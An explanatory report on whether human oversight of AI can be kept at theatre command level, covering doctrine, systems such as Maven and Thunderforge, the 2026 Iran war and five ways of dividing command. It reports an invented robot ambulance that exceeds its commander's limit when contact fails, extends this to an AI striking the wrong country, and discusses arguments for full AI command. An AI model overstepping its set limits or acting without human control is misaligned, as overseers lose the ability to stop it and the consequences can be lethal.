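# Human oversight of AI at operational and theatre command levels: whether nations could agree to keep humans in the loop

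## What do operational and theatre commanders decide?

Human oversight of military AI means the arrangements that let people direct, check and stop the AI systems armed forces use. Most public argument about it concerns weapons, such as whether a drone may choose its own target and who is responsible for the result. But armed forces now also use AI further up the chain of command, in the headquarters that plan and run campaigns. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, describe a shift from AI as a tool inside individual weapons to AI as a part of planning and command. Whether rival states could agree to keep humans in charge of that work depends a good deal on what the work involves, which is very different from firing a weapon.

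### Three levels of war

Doctrine, the written principles that armed forces teach and plan by, divides war into three levels. At the strategic level, a government decides what it wants from a war and what it will risk to get it. At the tactical level, ships, squadrons and battalions fight. At the operational level, between these two, commanders and their staffs plan and run campaigns, deciding which battles to seek, in what order, with what forces and for which national aim. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) describes the operational level as the link between tactical activity and strategic objectives. American doctrine divides the work similarly. According to the *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, a digest of the US manual on joint planning, strategic-level planners give the president and the secretary of defense options, and operational-level planners turn national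 guidance into specific activities.

A theatre command is the headquarters that directs all the forces of a state or alliance in one large region. In the United States, the regional combatant commands, such as Indo-Pacific Command and Central Command, are theatre headquarters. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have had five theatre commands since 2016: Eastern, Southern, Western, Northern and Central. The Eastern command faces Taiwan. NATO has three joint force commands, at Brunssum in the Netherlands, Naples in Italy and Norfolk in Virginia. "Joint" means that land, sea and air forces serve under one commander.

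These headquarters are not all at exactly the same level of command. In NATO, the member governments, meeting as the North Atlantic Council, direct the military-strategic headquarters, SHAPE. SHAPE tasks the joint force commands, which task the headquarters of the land, sea and air components. An American combatant commander does some of SHAPE's job as well as a joint force commander's, advising political leaders on their options and then running the campaign they choose. So a theatre commander belongs to the operational level but often does strategic work too.

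### From directive to order

A campaign plan starts with a directive from above, which NATO staff turn into a finished plan in seven steps. They begin by working out how much time they have. As a rule of thumb, a headquarters should spend no more than a third of that time reaching the commander's decision, because the headquarters below it still have to make their own plans.

In the next step, mission analysis, the staff identify what the force must achieve, what limits law, treaties and governments have placed on it, and what they must assume where facts are missing. NATO wants the commander personally involved in this step. It produces a restated mission (who does what, when, where and why) and a first version of the commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose and desired end that leaves subordinates to choose their own means. The intent also states which risks the commander will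 and will not accept.

The staff then draft courses of action, each a complete option for carrying out the mission. They start with the enemy's options, then draft their own force's. Each of their own options must be possible in the time and space available, justify its probable losses and use of resources, be complete, differ enough from the others, and accomplish the mission within the guidance. The staff repair or discard any option that fails, and discarded options never reach the commander. The commander receives the rest in outline and can strike some out, add others or change the criteria for choosing among them.

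The staff then wargame the surviving options, ideally against both the enemy's most likely moves and its most dangerous ones. According to NATO, a wargame reveals risks and opportunities but does not validate an option or rule one out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains why in its work on decision-support systems, the software that sorts information and recommends actions to a human who decides. It says no system can remove all the uncertainty from a question such as what the enemy will do.

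The staff then compare the options against the commander's criteria and recommend one. The commander may accept it, change it, merge it with another or ask the staff for a new one, and should explain the choice, including its risks. The chosen option becomes a concept of operations, which the next commander up must approve, and then the full operation plan and the orders to the components.

After the order is issued, the staff keep assessing whether the force's actions are having the effects they hoped for, and they revise the plan accordingly. A good plan already includes branches, which are alternatives for when a phase goes better or worse than expected, and sequels, which cover what follows that phase. It also marks decision points, events at which the commander expects to have to make a choice. NATO gives the mundane example of deciding when to move the theatre's supply base because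 a ground attack threatens its present site.

### What the commander settles

Most of the decisions a theatre commander makes during a campaign are about allocation. The commander decides which forces go where and which arrive first, what to hold in reserve, and which kinds of target take priority. The commander also decides whether operations run one after another or at the same time, and which is the main effort in each phase. These decisions commit thousands of people and are hard to reverse once forces are under way.

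Commanders also make decisions about authority. Under NATO's doctrine of mission command, the commander sets the intent and leaves execution to subordinates, so the commander has to decide how much authority to delegate, to whom, and for which phase. The commander also has to recognise when to seek approval from above. Rules of engagement, the orders that specify when and against whom a force may use violence, are set at a higher level, and a commander who needs wider ones must request them. In NATO, the political level also sets the conditions for ending an operation, and individual nations can attach caveats to the use of their own troops. Software does well at many allocation problems, but a better optimiser does not obviously help a commander decide whether to delegate or whether to ask political leaders first, because those are questions about who decides.

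### How long they have

A staff may work on a campaign plan for months. Once the fighting starts, the air war largely sets the staff's daily schedule. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the American schedule, the joint air tasking cycle, which needs 72 hours of preparation for each 24-hour day of flying.

| Stage | Hours before the flying day begins | Product |
|---|---|---|
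| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Directive for the day's air operations |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | One ranked target list for the joint force |
| Matching weapons and aircraft to targets | 48 to 18 | Master air attack plan |
| Writing and sending the order | 18 to 12 | Air tasking order, with airspace and radio instructions |
| Execution | 0, then for 24 hours | The sorties themselves |

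A new flying day begins every 24 hours, so one order is always being carried out while about three more are at different stages of preparation. A cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets. For each target, planners need a suitable weapon and an aircraft that can carry it past the air defences. The aircraft needs a crew, a radio frequency, fuel from an airborne tanker and perhaps an escort. Often some targets have no ideal match, and the planners have to repeat the matching.

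The three-day timeline dates from the Vietnam War and has long frustrated commanders. By one eyewitness account, General Tommy Franks grew repeatedly frustrated during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a couple of dozen targets already on file would suddenly become urgent but still had to wait three or four days. A faster process, dynamic targeting, exists for targets that nobody foresaw, but it relies on a small number of aircraft held on call. The U.S. Air Force's *The Tasking Cycle* allows the timeline's length to vary between theatres according to the joint force commander's guidance.

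Missile defence leaves operators much less time to decide. The US Army's C-RAM gun system detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds, which are in the air for well under a minute. An operator certifies the target by pressing a button, and the gun then fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds at it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a former operator who thought that even this single button press was close to the limit of human reaction. The larger Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, which date from the 1980s, can engage missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators switch that mode on, so the human decision is mostly made earlier, when someone chooses the mode.

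### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control suit machines like these. A human is *in the loop* if the system can't act until a human approves. A human is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while a human watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* if the system acts and no human is ready to stop it in time. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, finds an early form of the idea in a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human and those without.

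The terms work reasonably well for a single weapon, since there is one target, one shot and one moment at which somebody could say no. Even then, the classification can be disputed. The C-RAM operator is formally in the loop, but some critics would count that operator as out of it because a few seconds leave no room for judgement. The classification also depends heavily on which task the loop covers. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. A driver using it is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but only on the loop if the task is keeping a safe distance.

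A campaign plan makes this much worse because the commander signs once for hundreds of linked choices. That signature puts the commander in the loop if the loop is the plan, but no theatre commander was ever in the loop for choosing the weapon for one bridge. The commander can't easily approve the plan line by line either, because the lines depend on one another, and removing one tanker means moving several strikes. The signature also covers conditional choices, the branches that the force will follow if certain things happen next week. The staff throw out the options that fail their tests before the commander sees the plan, so whoever applies the tests (a colonel or a program) has already shaped the decision.

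Commanders were signing plans they had not read in full long before headquarters used AI, so the problem is largely an old one. But doctrine has never relied on the signature alone for control. It also has the commander write the intent, set the criteria, review the early options and hear the wargame results, which spreads control over the whole planning period. Having "a human in the loop" when the plan is signed does not guarantee that the commander takes part in any of these earlier steps.

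Public assurances tend to focus on individual shots, though a theatre commander personally decides very few of them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in a March 2026 post quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. DiNapoli proposes that the Pentagon stop using the term "loop" and ask for "meaningful human control" instead, a contested standard under which a human must understand and be able to change what a system does, as well as formally approve it. The older terms are still useful as rough labels if one first says which decision the loop covers.

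### An invented case: the blockade

Suppose a large, nuclear-armed state declares a blockade of an island off its coast. Its warships turn merchant vessels back and have sunk one. A rival power, also nuclear-armed, has promised to keep the island supplied. The rival's government orders its theatre commander to reopen the sea lanes and allows her to strike the ships enforcing the blockade. It has not authorised any action against the blockading state's mainland. On the ninth night, she has three matters to consider.

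(a) The first is tomorrow's air plan. Its roughly 400 sorties cover strikes on warships and minelayers, escort for a convoy, refuelling, jamming and rescue. The plan is based on guidance she gave three days ago, when the convoy was due to take a different route. Many theatre commanders would leave this approval to their air commander, but she has kept it. She gets a forty-minute briefing and a single signature line for the whole plan.

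(b) Her staff also propose striking missile sites on the mainland as well as ships. The military case is good, since missiles from those sites have hit two of her destroyers and will probably hit more. But the other government may see strikes on its own soil as the start of a much larger war, and her intelligence officers cannot rule out that some of the launchers carry nuclear missiles. She has a day or two to decide. Her orders do not let her approve the strikes, so she can either drop the idea or ask her political leaders for wider rules of engagement, with her advice attached.

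(c) At ten past two in the morning, an early-warning radar goes silent. It may have been attacked, but a failed power supply would look the same on her screen. The radar helps defend her fleet and also watches for nuclear missiles heading for her own country. A satellite has detected a flash on the mainland coast that could be a launch, and a mobile launcher nearby will probably be gone in ten minutes. Her rules allow her to hit back at whatever attacks her forces, but lawyers would have to judge whether that includes a launcher on the mainland, and getting a decision from the capital could take most of the ten minutes.

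## What does AI already do in these headquarters?

An American commander facing that blockade in late 2026 would probably meet AI first in her air plan. Her staff would have worked on the plan's targets in the Maven Smart System, the best-known American decision-support system. Every US combatant command now holds licences for it. Newer projects are meant to help with her second problem too, drafting options for the campaign. Most of the detailed evidence is American, and much of it comes from officials and companies with a stake in the software.

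### The Maven Smart System

Maven began in April 2017 as an attempt to apply machine learning to drone video. Google was the first contractor but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over and turned the project into a full command system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. That figure comes from Palantir's own demonstrations. Image-recognition software puts yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another tool then recommends a weapon for each target and the aircraft, gun or launcher to deliver it.

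The software proposes a strike, and a human decides whether to carry it out. In the Army's version, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe it, once the human approves, the system automatically sends the target data and the order to fire to an artillery unit.

The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters, first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the corps needed only 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Advocates often repeat this comparison, but it measures only the number of staff, not whether the 20 chose targets as well as the 2,000 had.

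Use of Maven has grown very quickly since. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October. Its units now file their situation reports through a Maven application. Many of the 100,000 users presumably use Maven for routine work like this and never work on target lists.

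Several headquarters under three- and four-star officers, the ranks that run campaigns, already brief from Maven's displays instead of slides, according to a footnote in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's study. For theatre command, this may matter more than the user count, because the commander's picture of the war then comes through the same system that recommends targets. NATO bought its own version in March 2025 for the command structure that SHAPE heads, though the purchase alone doesn't show how much NATO's planners rely on it.

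Maven now also includes large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The Pentagon began with Anthropic's Claude and later added the Grok Gov Model, a version of xAI's Grok. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said Maven's users process the equivalent of up to six million pages of text a day on the top-secret network.

### What other work suits such software?

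Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco looked for operational-level tasks, beyond targeting, where similar software might save as much labour. They wanted tasks that need a lot of data, coordination and staff, and that take long enough to hold up everything else. Their two examples are keeping artillery supplied with ammunition and running the air tasking cycle.

Maven already holds the list of planned targets, from which one can estimate how many shells each unit will need. If it also had data on ammunition stocks, trucks and road conditions, it could always have a draft ammunition order ready for a commander to check and send.

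The air tasking cycle is harder, and their verdict varies by stage:

- They leave out the first stage, objectives and guidance, as mainly strategic planning.
- Software could keep one current target list in place of the spreadsheets and slides that commands now struggle to keep in step. An out-of-date copy can be deadly, since it may still list a target that someone has since moved to the no-strike list.
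- Choosing weapons and planning individual missions still needs experienced people, although software could gather the information for them.
- Assigning aircraft to the whole set of missions suits software best. Planners currently need 12 to 18 hours for this. An algorithm could do it in minutes, and the review would take a few hours more.
- Writing the orders could become almost a push-button job.

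They compare assigning aircraft to routing parcels, which FedEx and Amazon do with algorithms. The military task is somewhat harder, because aircraft can be shot at and targets can move. But the underlying scheduling problem is similar, and companies solve it every day on a huge scale.

Neither tool exists yet. Some of the newer programs the Air Force has added to the decades-old system that produces its air tasking orders use AI, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found none that manages the whole cycle. They think the main obstacle is data, because much of what a planner needs is in spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats. People would therefore still do most of the work on the air plan in the blockade case, even if AI had found many of the targets.

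### Drafting the options

Thunderforge is the American project that comes closest to the work of a campaign staff. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced it in March 2025 as a tool for operational and theatre-level planning. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and software for AI systems, won the prototype contract, and Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to be the first users. Planners would enter intelligence, the state of their forces and the commander's guidance. AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps without a prompt for each, would draft courses of action and test them in simulated wargames. The planners would decide what to keep. These are the project's aims, and they don't show how good the drafts are or how often a staff uses them.

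Agent Network is newer. It is one of seven "pace-setting projects" in the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a release from the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, names the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners. According to the release, agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The release also promises that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders stay in charge of every decision.

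Even with that promise, a commander could be in charge of every decision among the options the agents present without knowing what they left out. If agents reduce a large number of reports to a few options within seconds, they do most of the sifting that a staff does now. The Pentagon says it will test the system throughout development and fielding, so it may find ways to show commanders the discarded options too.

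US Army Pacific, the Army headquarters under Indo-Pacific Command, opens every commander's update with a discussion of uses for generative or agentic AI, which its commander, General Ronald Clark, calls a "data minute". The defence commentator Kris Osborn, who described the practice in 2026, adds that the Army uses generative AI to present mission analysis and threat scenarios to planners, under human supervision. If so, this is a bigger step than using AI to produce target lists faster, because NATO wants commanders personally involved in mission analysis. But Osborn uses "data minute" loosely, for both the discussion and what the AI produces, and his account doesn't make clear whether staff routinely start from an AI's analysis or are still talking about doing so.

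### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Despite its name, the command will consist of people, not an AI, and its job is to build and supply drones and other autonomous systems for the rest of the forces, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Oliverio (2026) writes in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that it is meant to fix slow procurement. It will have "service-like authorities" (Yeni Şafak, *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command*), which presumably means that it can buy equipment much as the Army or Navy does. Each service will also set up its own component, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare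 Command*.

The command does not yet have a permanent commander. Its launch is planned for October 2027 and first needs approval from Congress, according to *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (From the Trenches World Report), a weak source for both points.

A separate body has almost the same name. In April 2026 the head of Southern Command, the US theatre headquarters for Latin America, ordered the creation of a SOUTHCOM Autonomous Warfare Command, according to U.S. Southern Command's *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Because it answers to a theatre commander, it will probably affect how a campaign runs sooner than the national command will. There is no sign in either case that software will give orders to the headquarters' own forces.

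### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. Two official figures for the pace of the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, come from Stanley. *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) quotes his sworn court declaration from June, which said that Maven's "frontier workflows" had enabled US forces to use over 2,000 munitions on 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. In September he said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. The averages are about 500 targets a day for the first four days and about 340 a day over the whole period. Press reports also give a figure of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

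These large numbers are weak evidence of what AI contributed. Staffs using the old air tasking cycle already routinely handled hundreds of targets a day. They also prepare target lists for years before a war, and they have the most to strike in its first days. It would be more useful to know how many people and hours the work took, or how many of the targets were unknown the day before. Stanley's totals don't show either of these, or how carefully anyone reviewed each target.

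Stanley also had reasons to credit the software. His office was due to take over oversight of Maven that spring. His sworn June declaration was for a Mississippi lawsuit over the gas turbines that power xAI's data centres, in which the government was arguing that national security depended on keeping them running. He called the strike figure a testament to the efficiency that the Grok Gov Model made possible. But he did not explain how operators used Grok in combat, according to *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026). His phrase "enabled US forces to deploy" could cover anything from finding a target to summarising reports about it.

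It is unclear which language model was used in those first four days. Federal agencies had ended their contracts with Anthropic in February, after the company refused to allow its models to be used for fully autonomous strikes or mass surveillance of Americans. Yet officials acknowledged in March that operations related to Iran still used Claude, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI used in US military operations against Iran*. The Washington Post reported the same month that planners had used Maven together with Claude, and that Maven had identified possible targets in Iran and supplied their precise locations. That is the most specific account of what Maven did, but the Pentagon has not confirmed it in the statements described here.

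xAI went further in October, telling a federal appeals court that the American military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict". Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) quotes the brief, which does not name the conflict and cites declarations from the lower court. It may well rest on Stanley's own statement, so it hardly counts as independent confirmation.

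Officials have confirmed that US forces used Maven, with a language model inside it, in the campaign and struck targets at the rate Stanley gave. His claim that AI made this rate possible is plausible. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, said his staff used to leave much of their information unread because they had too few analysts. Software would help with that. But Stanley has not said how many targets Maven proposed or how many of those a human rejected, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the selection Maven did.

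All of this concerns American forces. Israel has its own systems, Gospel and Lavender, which became known during the war in Gaza for recommending buildings and people as targets, but their use there does not show what the Israeli staff used against Iran.

### China, Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine's main system is Delta, a digital map that combines drone video, satellite images and reports from units so that headquarters at different levels see the same enemy positions. Software helps spot vehicles in the video, and officers decide what to do about them. Delta is more like the part of Maven that builds a picture of the battlefield than like Thunderforge.

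Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report only "experimentation" by China with strategic and tactical decision-support systems. Outsiders mostly learn about the PLA's software from procurement notices and articles by Chinese officers. These are good evidence of what the PLA wants, but they reveal little about what its five theatre commands use each day. Chinese researchers have tested AI commanders in simulated battles, but those were laboratory tests.

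Russia is harder still to assess. It has a command network called Akatsiya-M for its army and military-district headquarters, but it is unclear how much AI the network contains. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco name no Russian system in their summary of adoption abroad.

American officers sometimes fill this gap with confident claims. Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI. His example was a weapon that senses movement and fires automatically. Such a weapon would be worrying, but it is tactical, so it isn't evidence of whether humans or AI plan Russian or Chinese campaigns. Even for American systems, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who had direct access to Maven, say their knowledge of what is currently in use is limited, partly because so much is classified.

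### Which steps does a machine perform first?

The American evidence allows a rough division of the planning cycle according to what AI does before a human has done it.

| Step | What AI does first | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Setting objectives and intent | Nothing on record | – |
| Mission analysis | Presents an analysis and threat scenarios to planners | One loose account, from US Army Pacific |
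| Drafting courses of action | Turns intelligence into options | Announced purpose of Thunderforge and Agent Network |
| Wargaming | Tries out the drafts in simulation | Announced purpose of Thunderforge |
| Finding targets | Marks possible targets in images and other data | Maven's standard function, with press reports of its use against Iran |
| Matching weapons to targets | Recommends a weapon and a launcher or aircraft | In use for Army artillery, where a human approves |
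| Building the daily air plan | Would assign aircraft to missions | A proposal |
| Choosing the option | Nothing on record | – |

AI is best established in finding targets and matching weapons to them, where there is a lot of data and a fairly clear test of success. Headquarters have only begun to use it to draft options, but this change deserves the most attention because the first draft shapes what everyone else discusses.

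No public evidence shows any state using AI command at this level, meaning that an AI system issues binding orders to forces without a human approving each one. For the United States, repeated official assurances and what is known of how Maven works also suggest that this is not happening. For China and Russia, there is little to go on beyond the absence of reports, which is weak evidence because both armed forces are secretive.

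How close AI is to command also depends on the kind of order. In the Army's artillery version of Maven, the software already recommends the strike and transmits the order, needing only a human's approval. Removing that approval would take a change of policy but probably very little new engineering. AI is much further from ordering a whole theatre's forces into a campaign, because that requires judgements about aims and risk that no fielded system is known to make.

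## How could command be divided between humans and AI?

Software already finds targets for theatre headquarters and is beginning to draft their options. A headquarters could stop there or hand over a good deal more. Writers on the subject use many names for the possibilities, but five arrangements cover most of them:

- AI as adviser: software supplies information and recommendations, and humans write the plans and orders.
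- AI as drafter: software writes complete orders, and a human approves or rejects each one.
- Command by intent: a human sets the purpose and the limits, and AI runs the campaign inside them while the human watches and can stop it.
- Full AI command: AI runs the campaign with no commander placed to stop it, and humans keep only the political decisions, such as whether to fight and when to make peace.
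- Reserved decisions: a rule lists the types of decision that only a human may take, and AI may take the others.

Command by intent and full AI command are both forms of AI command. They differ in whether a commander is still there to intervene.

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the US National Defense University describe five levels of autonomy, which help in comparing the five ways of dividing command. An assistive system gathers data and finds patterns. An advisory system ranks options and shapes courses of action. A supervisory system carries out limited tasks while a human oversees it. A system with conditional autonomy chooses and carries out actions within a set of missions that humans authorised beforehand. A highly autonomous system directs itself across complex environments, and its human overseers are no longer present when it acts.

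Each level has its own typical danger. At the first, people become overconfident in the data. At the second they see too few options, and at the third they watch passively. At the fourth nobody is clearly responsible, and at the fifth a war may escalate without anyone in clear command. Annett and Giordano argue that risk grows when humans stop questioning what the system gives them, which can happen at any level, and that autonomy is not dangerous in itself. They do not test this claim, but it is a useful warning against assuming that the adviser arrangement is safe because it is the lowest level.

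### AI as adviser

All Western armed forces officially maintain that humans must stay in the loop and bear sole responsibility for final decisions, according to Defense.info's *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence* (2026).

Chochtoulas and Nayyar (2026) wrote *The JAPCC AI Handbook* at the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, which advises NATO on air power. They point out to commanders that most military AI is narrow. A system that recognises vehicles in photographs or predicts when an engine will need repair does only that job. An officer who understands this can use the tool well and see through a salesman's claims. Chochtoulas and Nayyar regard AI with general, human-level abilities as theoretical and irrelevant to present operations.

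This part of the case depends on what AI can do now, and it is already somewhat weaker because the language models inside Maven can do a much wider range of tasks than an image recogniser. The argument from responsibility is stronger. If somebody must answer for the deaths in a campaign, it should be a person who actually made the decisions, and better software would not change that.

AI that only advises can still strongly influence a headquarters. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the alliance's development command, has a program called AI FELIX that reads incoming correspondence, labels it and sends it to the right team. It cut processing time by 80%. This isn't command, but it affects which officers see which documents, and a commander can't consider a report that never reached her staff.

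In an alliance, members' AI models may also disagree. An official quoted in Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) imagined two NATO members, each with a model trained on its own images and labels, sending contradictory reports to a NATO commander. The commander would have to decide which to believe. Human analysts contradict each other too, but a commander can call them in and ask why.

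### AI as drafter

Benjamin Jensen, a military strategy scholar and US Army reserve officer, writes in American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* that Napoleon would recognise the structure of a modern military staff. He thinks staffs have grown so large that the work of coordinating them cancels out much of their benefit. Large headquarters are also easy to find and hit, and he cites Russia's "Graveyard of Command Posts" in Ukraine as an example. He argues that AI agents that draft plans and courses of action would let a much smaller staff run several planning groups at once. The remaining officers would spend less time making slides and more time asking what could go wrong.

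At the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Jensen led a team that tested designs for such a staff. The team used three scenarios from a possible war over Taiwan: a joint blockade, a missile bombardment and an island landing. It preferred the Adaptive Staff Model, which keeps AI agents in continuous exchange with human planners and revises the plan as new information arrives. The commander receives options to consider, refine and put into effect. Jensen reports that this design beat the alternatives in every scenario with several AI models, though his article doesn't say by what measure.

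He stops a little short of having AI write complete orders for a commander to approve or reject, because in his account the commander still refines the options. Companies are keen to go further. Scale AI, the Thunderforge contractor, offers NATO commanders a "tireless digital staff" of agents that plan, test and coordinate actions in many steps, "under human authority".

The drafter arrangement is attractive because it could offer most of the speed of AI command while keeping a human signature on every order. But Jensen's best idea, a model in which planning never finishes, makes that signature harder to interpret. If the plan changes every hour, the commander must either approve it every hour or approve something that will soon be out of date.

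Volume is the other difficulty. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline*. That is more than one a minute, and humans still have to validate the targets. Avengers only finds targets, so a system that also wrote the orders would give reviewers more to check in each case. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would presumably get worse. An officer who has never built an air plan will also struggle to spot a bad one, and NATO C2COE, the alliance's centre of expertise on command, raises the risk of staff losing the skill they need to check a machine's work in its study of human-machine teams.

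### Command by intent

Mission command already lets human subordinates choose how to carry out their missions. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose treating AI systems in much the same way.

Four authors think that meaningful human control is the wrong standard for armed forces. They define it as requiring a person who oversees a system directly and can step in. An enemy can jam the link that person depends on, and close supervision gives up the speed that makes the system useful. The standard also fits badly with the way armed forces assign responsibility, since commanders already answer for subordinates who act on their own initiative. Under the authors' proposal, engineers would test and certify the machine beforehand, the commander would state the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine would then choose its own means.

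Their example is a robot ambulance in an invented battle. A soldier needs surgery, but the enemy's air defences make a flight too dangerous, so the commander sends the casualty in an uncrewed vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks the middle one for speed and cover, and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a change of route will add more than 5% to the journey. The vehicle soon slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3% and is within its limit. Then it meets a fallen tree, and the detour would add 7%. It reports this, but the message fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander hears of the detour while the vehicle is partway round and approves it, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

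Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success, the sort of initiative one would want from a human driver. They have a point, since the soldier might have died if the vehicle had waited beside the tree. But the vehicle exceeded its limit, and it was already on the detour when the approval came. The equivalent in a theatre headquarters would be an AI that loses contact with its commander, finds that one of her limits prevents it from achieving her purpose, and exceeds that limit. The result could be a strike on the wrong country's territory, a far more serious mistake than a 7% detour. Designers could make the system halt whenever it loses contact, but it would then lose much of the resilience that Hepworth and colleagues want from it.

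The proposal could apply to a campaign as well as to an ambulance. It offers a framework for all military AI, in which a machine that receives a mission could break it into parts and assign those to other machines. Robots would hold something like a rank to show what they are fit to do.

In 2020, R. J. Bunker assessed whether machines could meet the principles of mission command and gave a mixed "yes and no" for several, including shared understanding, intent and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change these answers to a qualified yes. They cite recent advances in AI, but they also rely on the ambulance story, which is weak support because they wrote the ending. They accept that a machine can't trust its commander in return. They also concede that researchers have not yet defined what it would mean for a machine to understand a mission, let alone measured it. This is a large gap because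 the arrangement depends on that understanding.

Even so, headquarters may drift towards command by intent without anyone arguing for it. Defense.info notes that fast operations tend to favour supervising a system over validating each of its actions. NATO Allied Command Transformation already describes the delay between information and decision as the greatest vulnerability on today's battlefield.

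### Full AI command

None of the writers discussed here defends full AI command. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, came closest when he wrote in The Economist in March 2025 that "with AI agents at the helm, battle strategies will adapt in real time". He predicted that the side with such agents would win before a less advanced enemy realised the fighting had begun. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, published by the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, quotes him and criticises this outlook as "technological mysticism". Wang also had a product to sell, since the Pentagon announced Thunderforge that same month. But he may not have meant full command by "at the helm", since his company's later paper for NATO puts the agents under human authority.

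Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng reject the arrangement but provide a better argument for it. Both work at China's National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu, who held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published in the PLA's official newspaper, Rong and Hu (2025) ask whether a state could give artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence, the authority to fire weapons. If the state refuses, they write, the weapons will deter its enemies much less. If it grants the authority, it puts human life and death in the hands of machines that have no connection to either.

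Their dilemma is about firing weapons, but it extends fairly naturally to a campaign. An enemy has less reason to kill a commander, or to cut her off from her capital, if the campaign will go on just as well without her. A defender of full AI command could also point out that governments already delegate campaigns to generals whose judgement few ministers can check. If an AI ran campaigns better than the general, keeping her in charge would lead to more deaths. This is the strongest case for full AI command, but it would need good evidence that the AI performs better.

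A general does more than choose well among military options. She can tell her government that its aims make no sense, and she can refuse an unlawful order. If she gives an unlawful order, a court can try her. An AI might be able to challenge a government's aims, and perhaps refuse unlawful orders if its makers wanted it to, but nobody can put it on trial. Soldiers may also object to being commanded by an AI. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed the machines than in teams where the machines directed them.

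Rong and Hu conclude that AI must stay under human control, because people may misuse it when acting on emotion and because it will never be free of the biases it learns from them. They also doubt that AGI would make war rarer. It might reduce miscalculation, but it could also make leaders overconfident, and if it favours attack over defence, whoever strikes first will have the advantage.

This is an opinion article, not a statement of Chinese policy, although the newspaper's editors review what they print for agreement with military and party positions. Its English translator found no visible follow-up and says that PLA writing on AI has since turned to practical matters such as procurement. Still, the article shows that two people close to the training of China's theatre commanders could publicly argue for human control and be frank about its military disadvantages.

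### Reserved decisions

Commanders have limited time, and most decisions in a campaign don't need them. Mark Baines, a consultant, suggests in *The human firewall* that commanders keep authority over intent, escalation, proportionality and consequence, and let AI speed up understanding and execution. (Proportionality is the legal rule that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain.) NATO C2COE (2025) likewise asks "at what positions do we need the Human in the Loop?"

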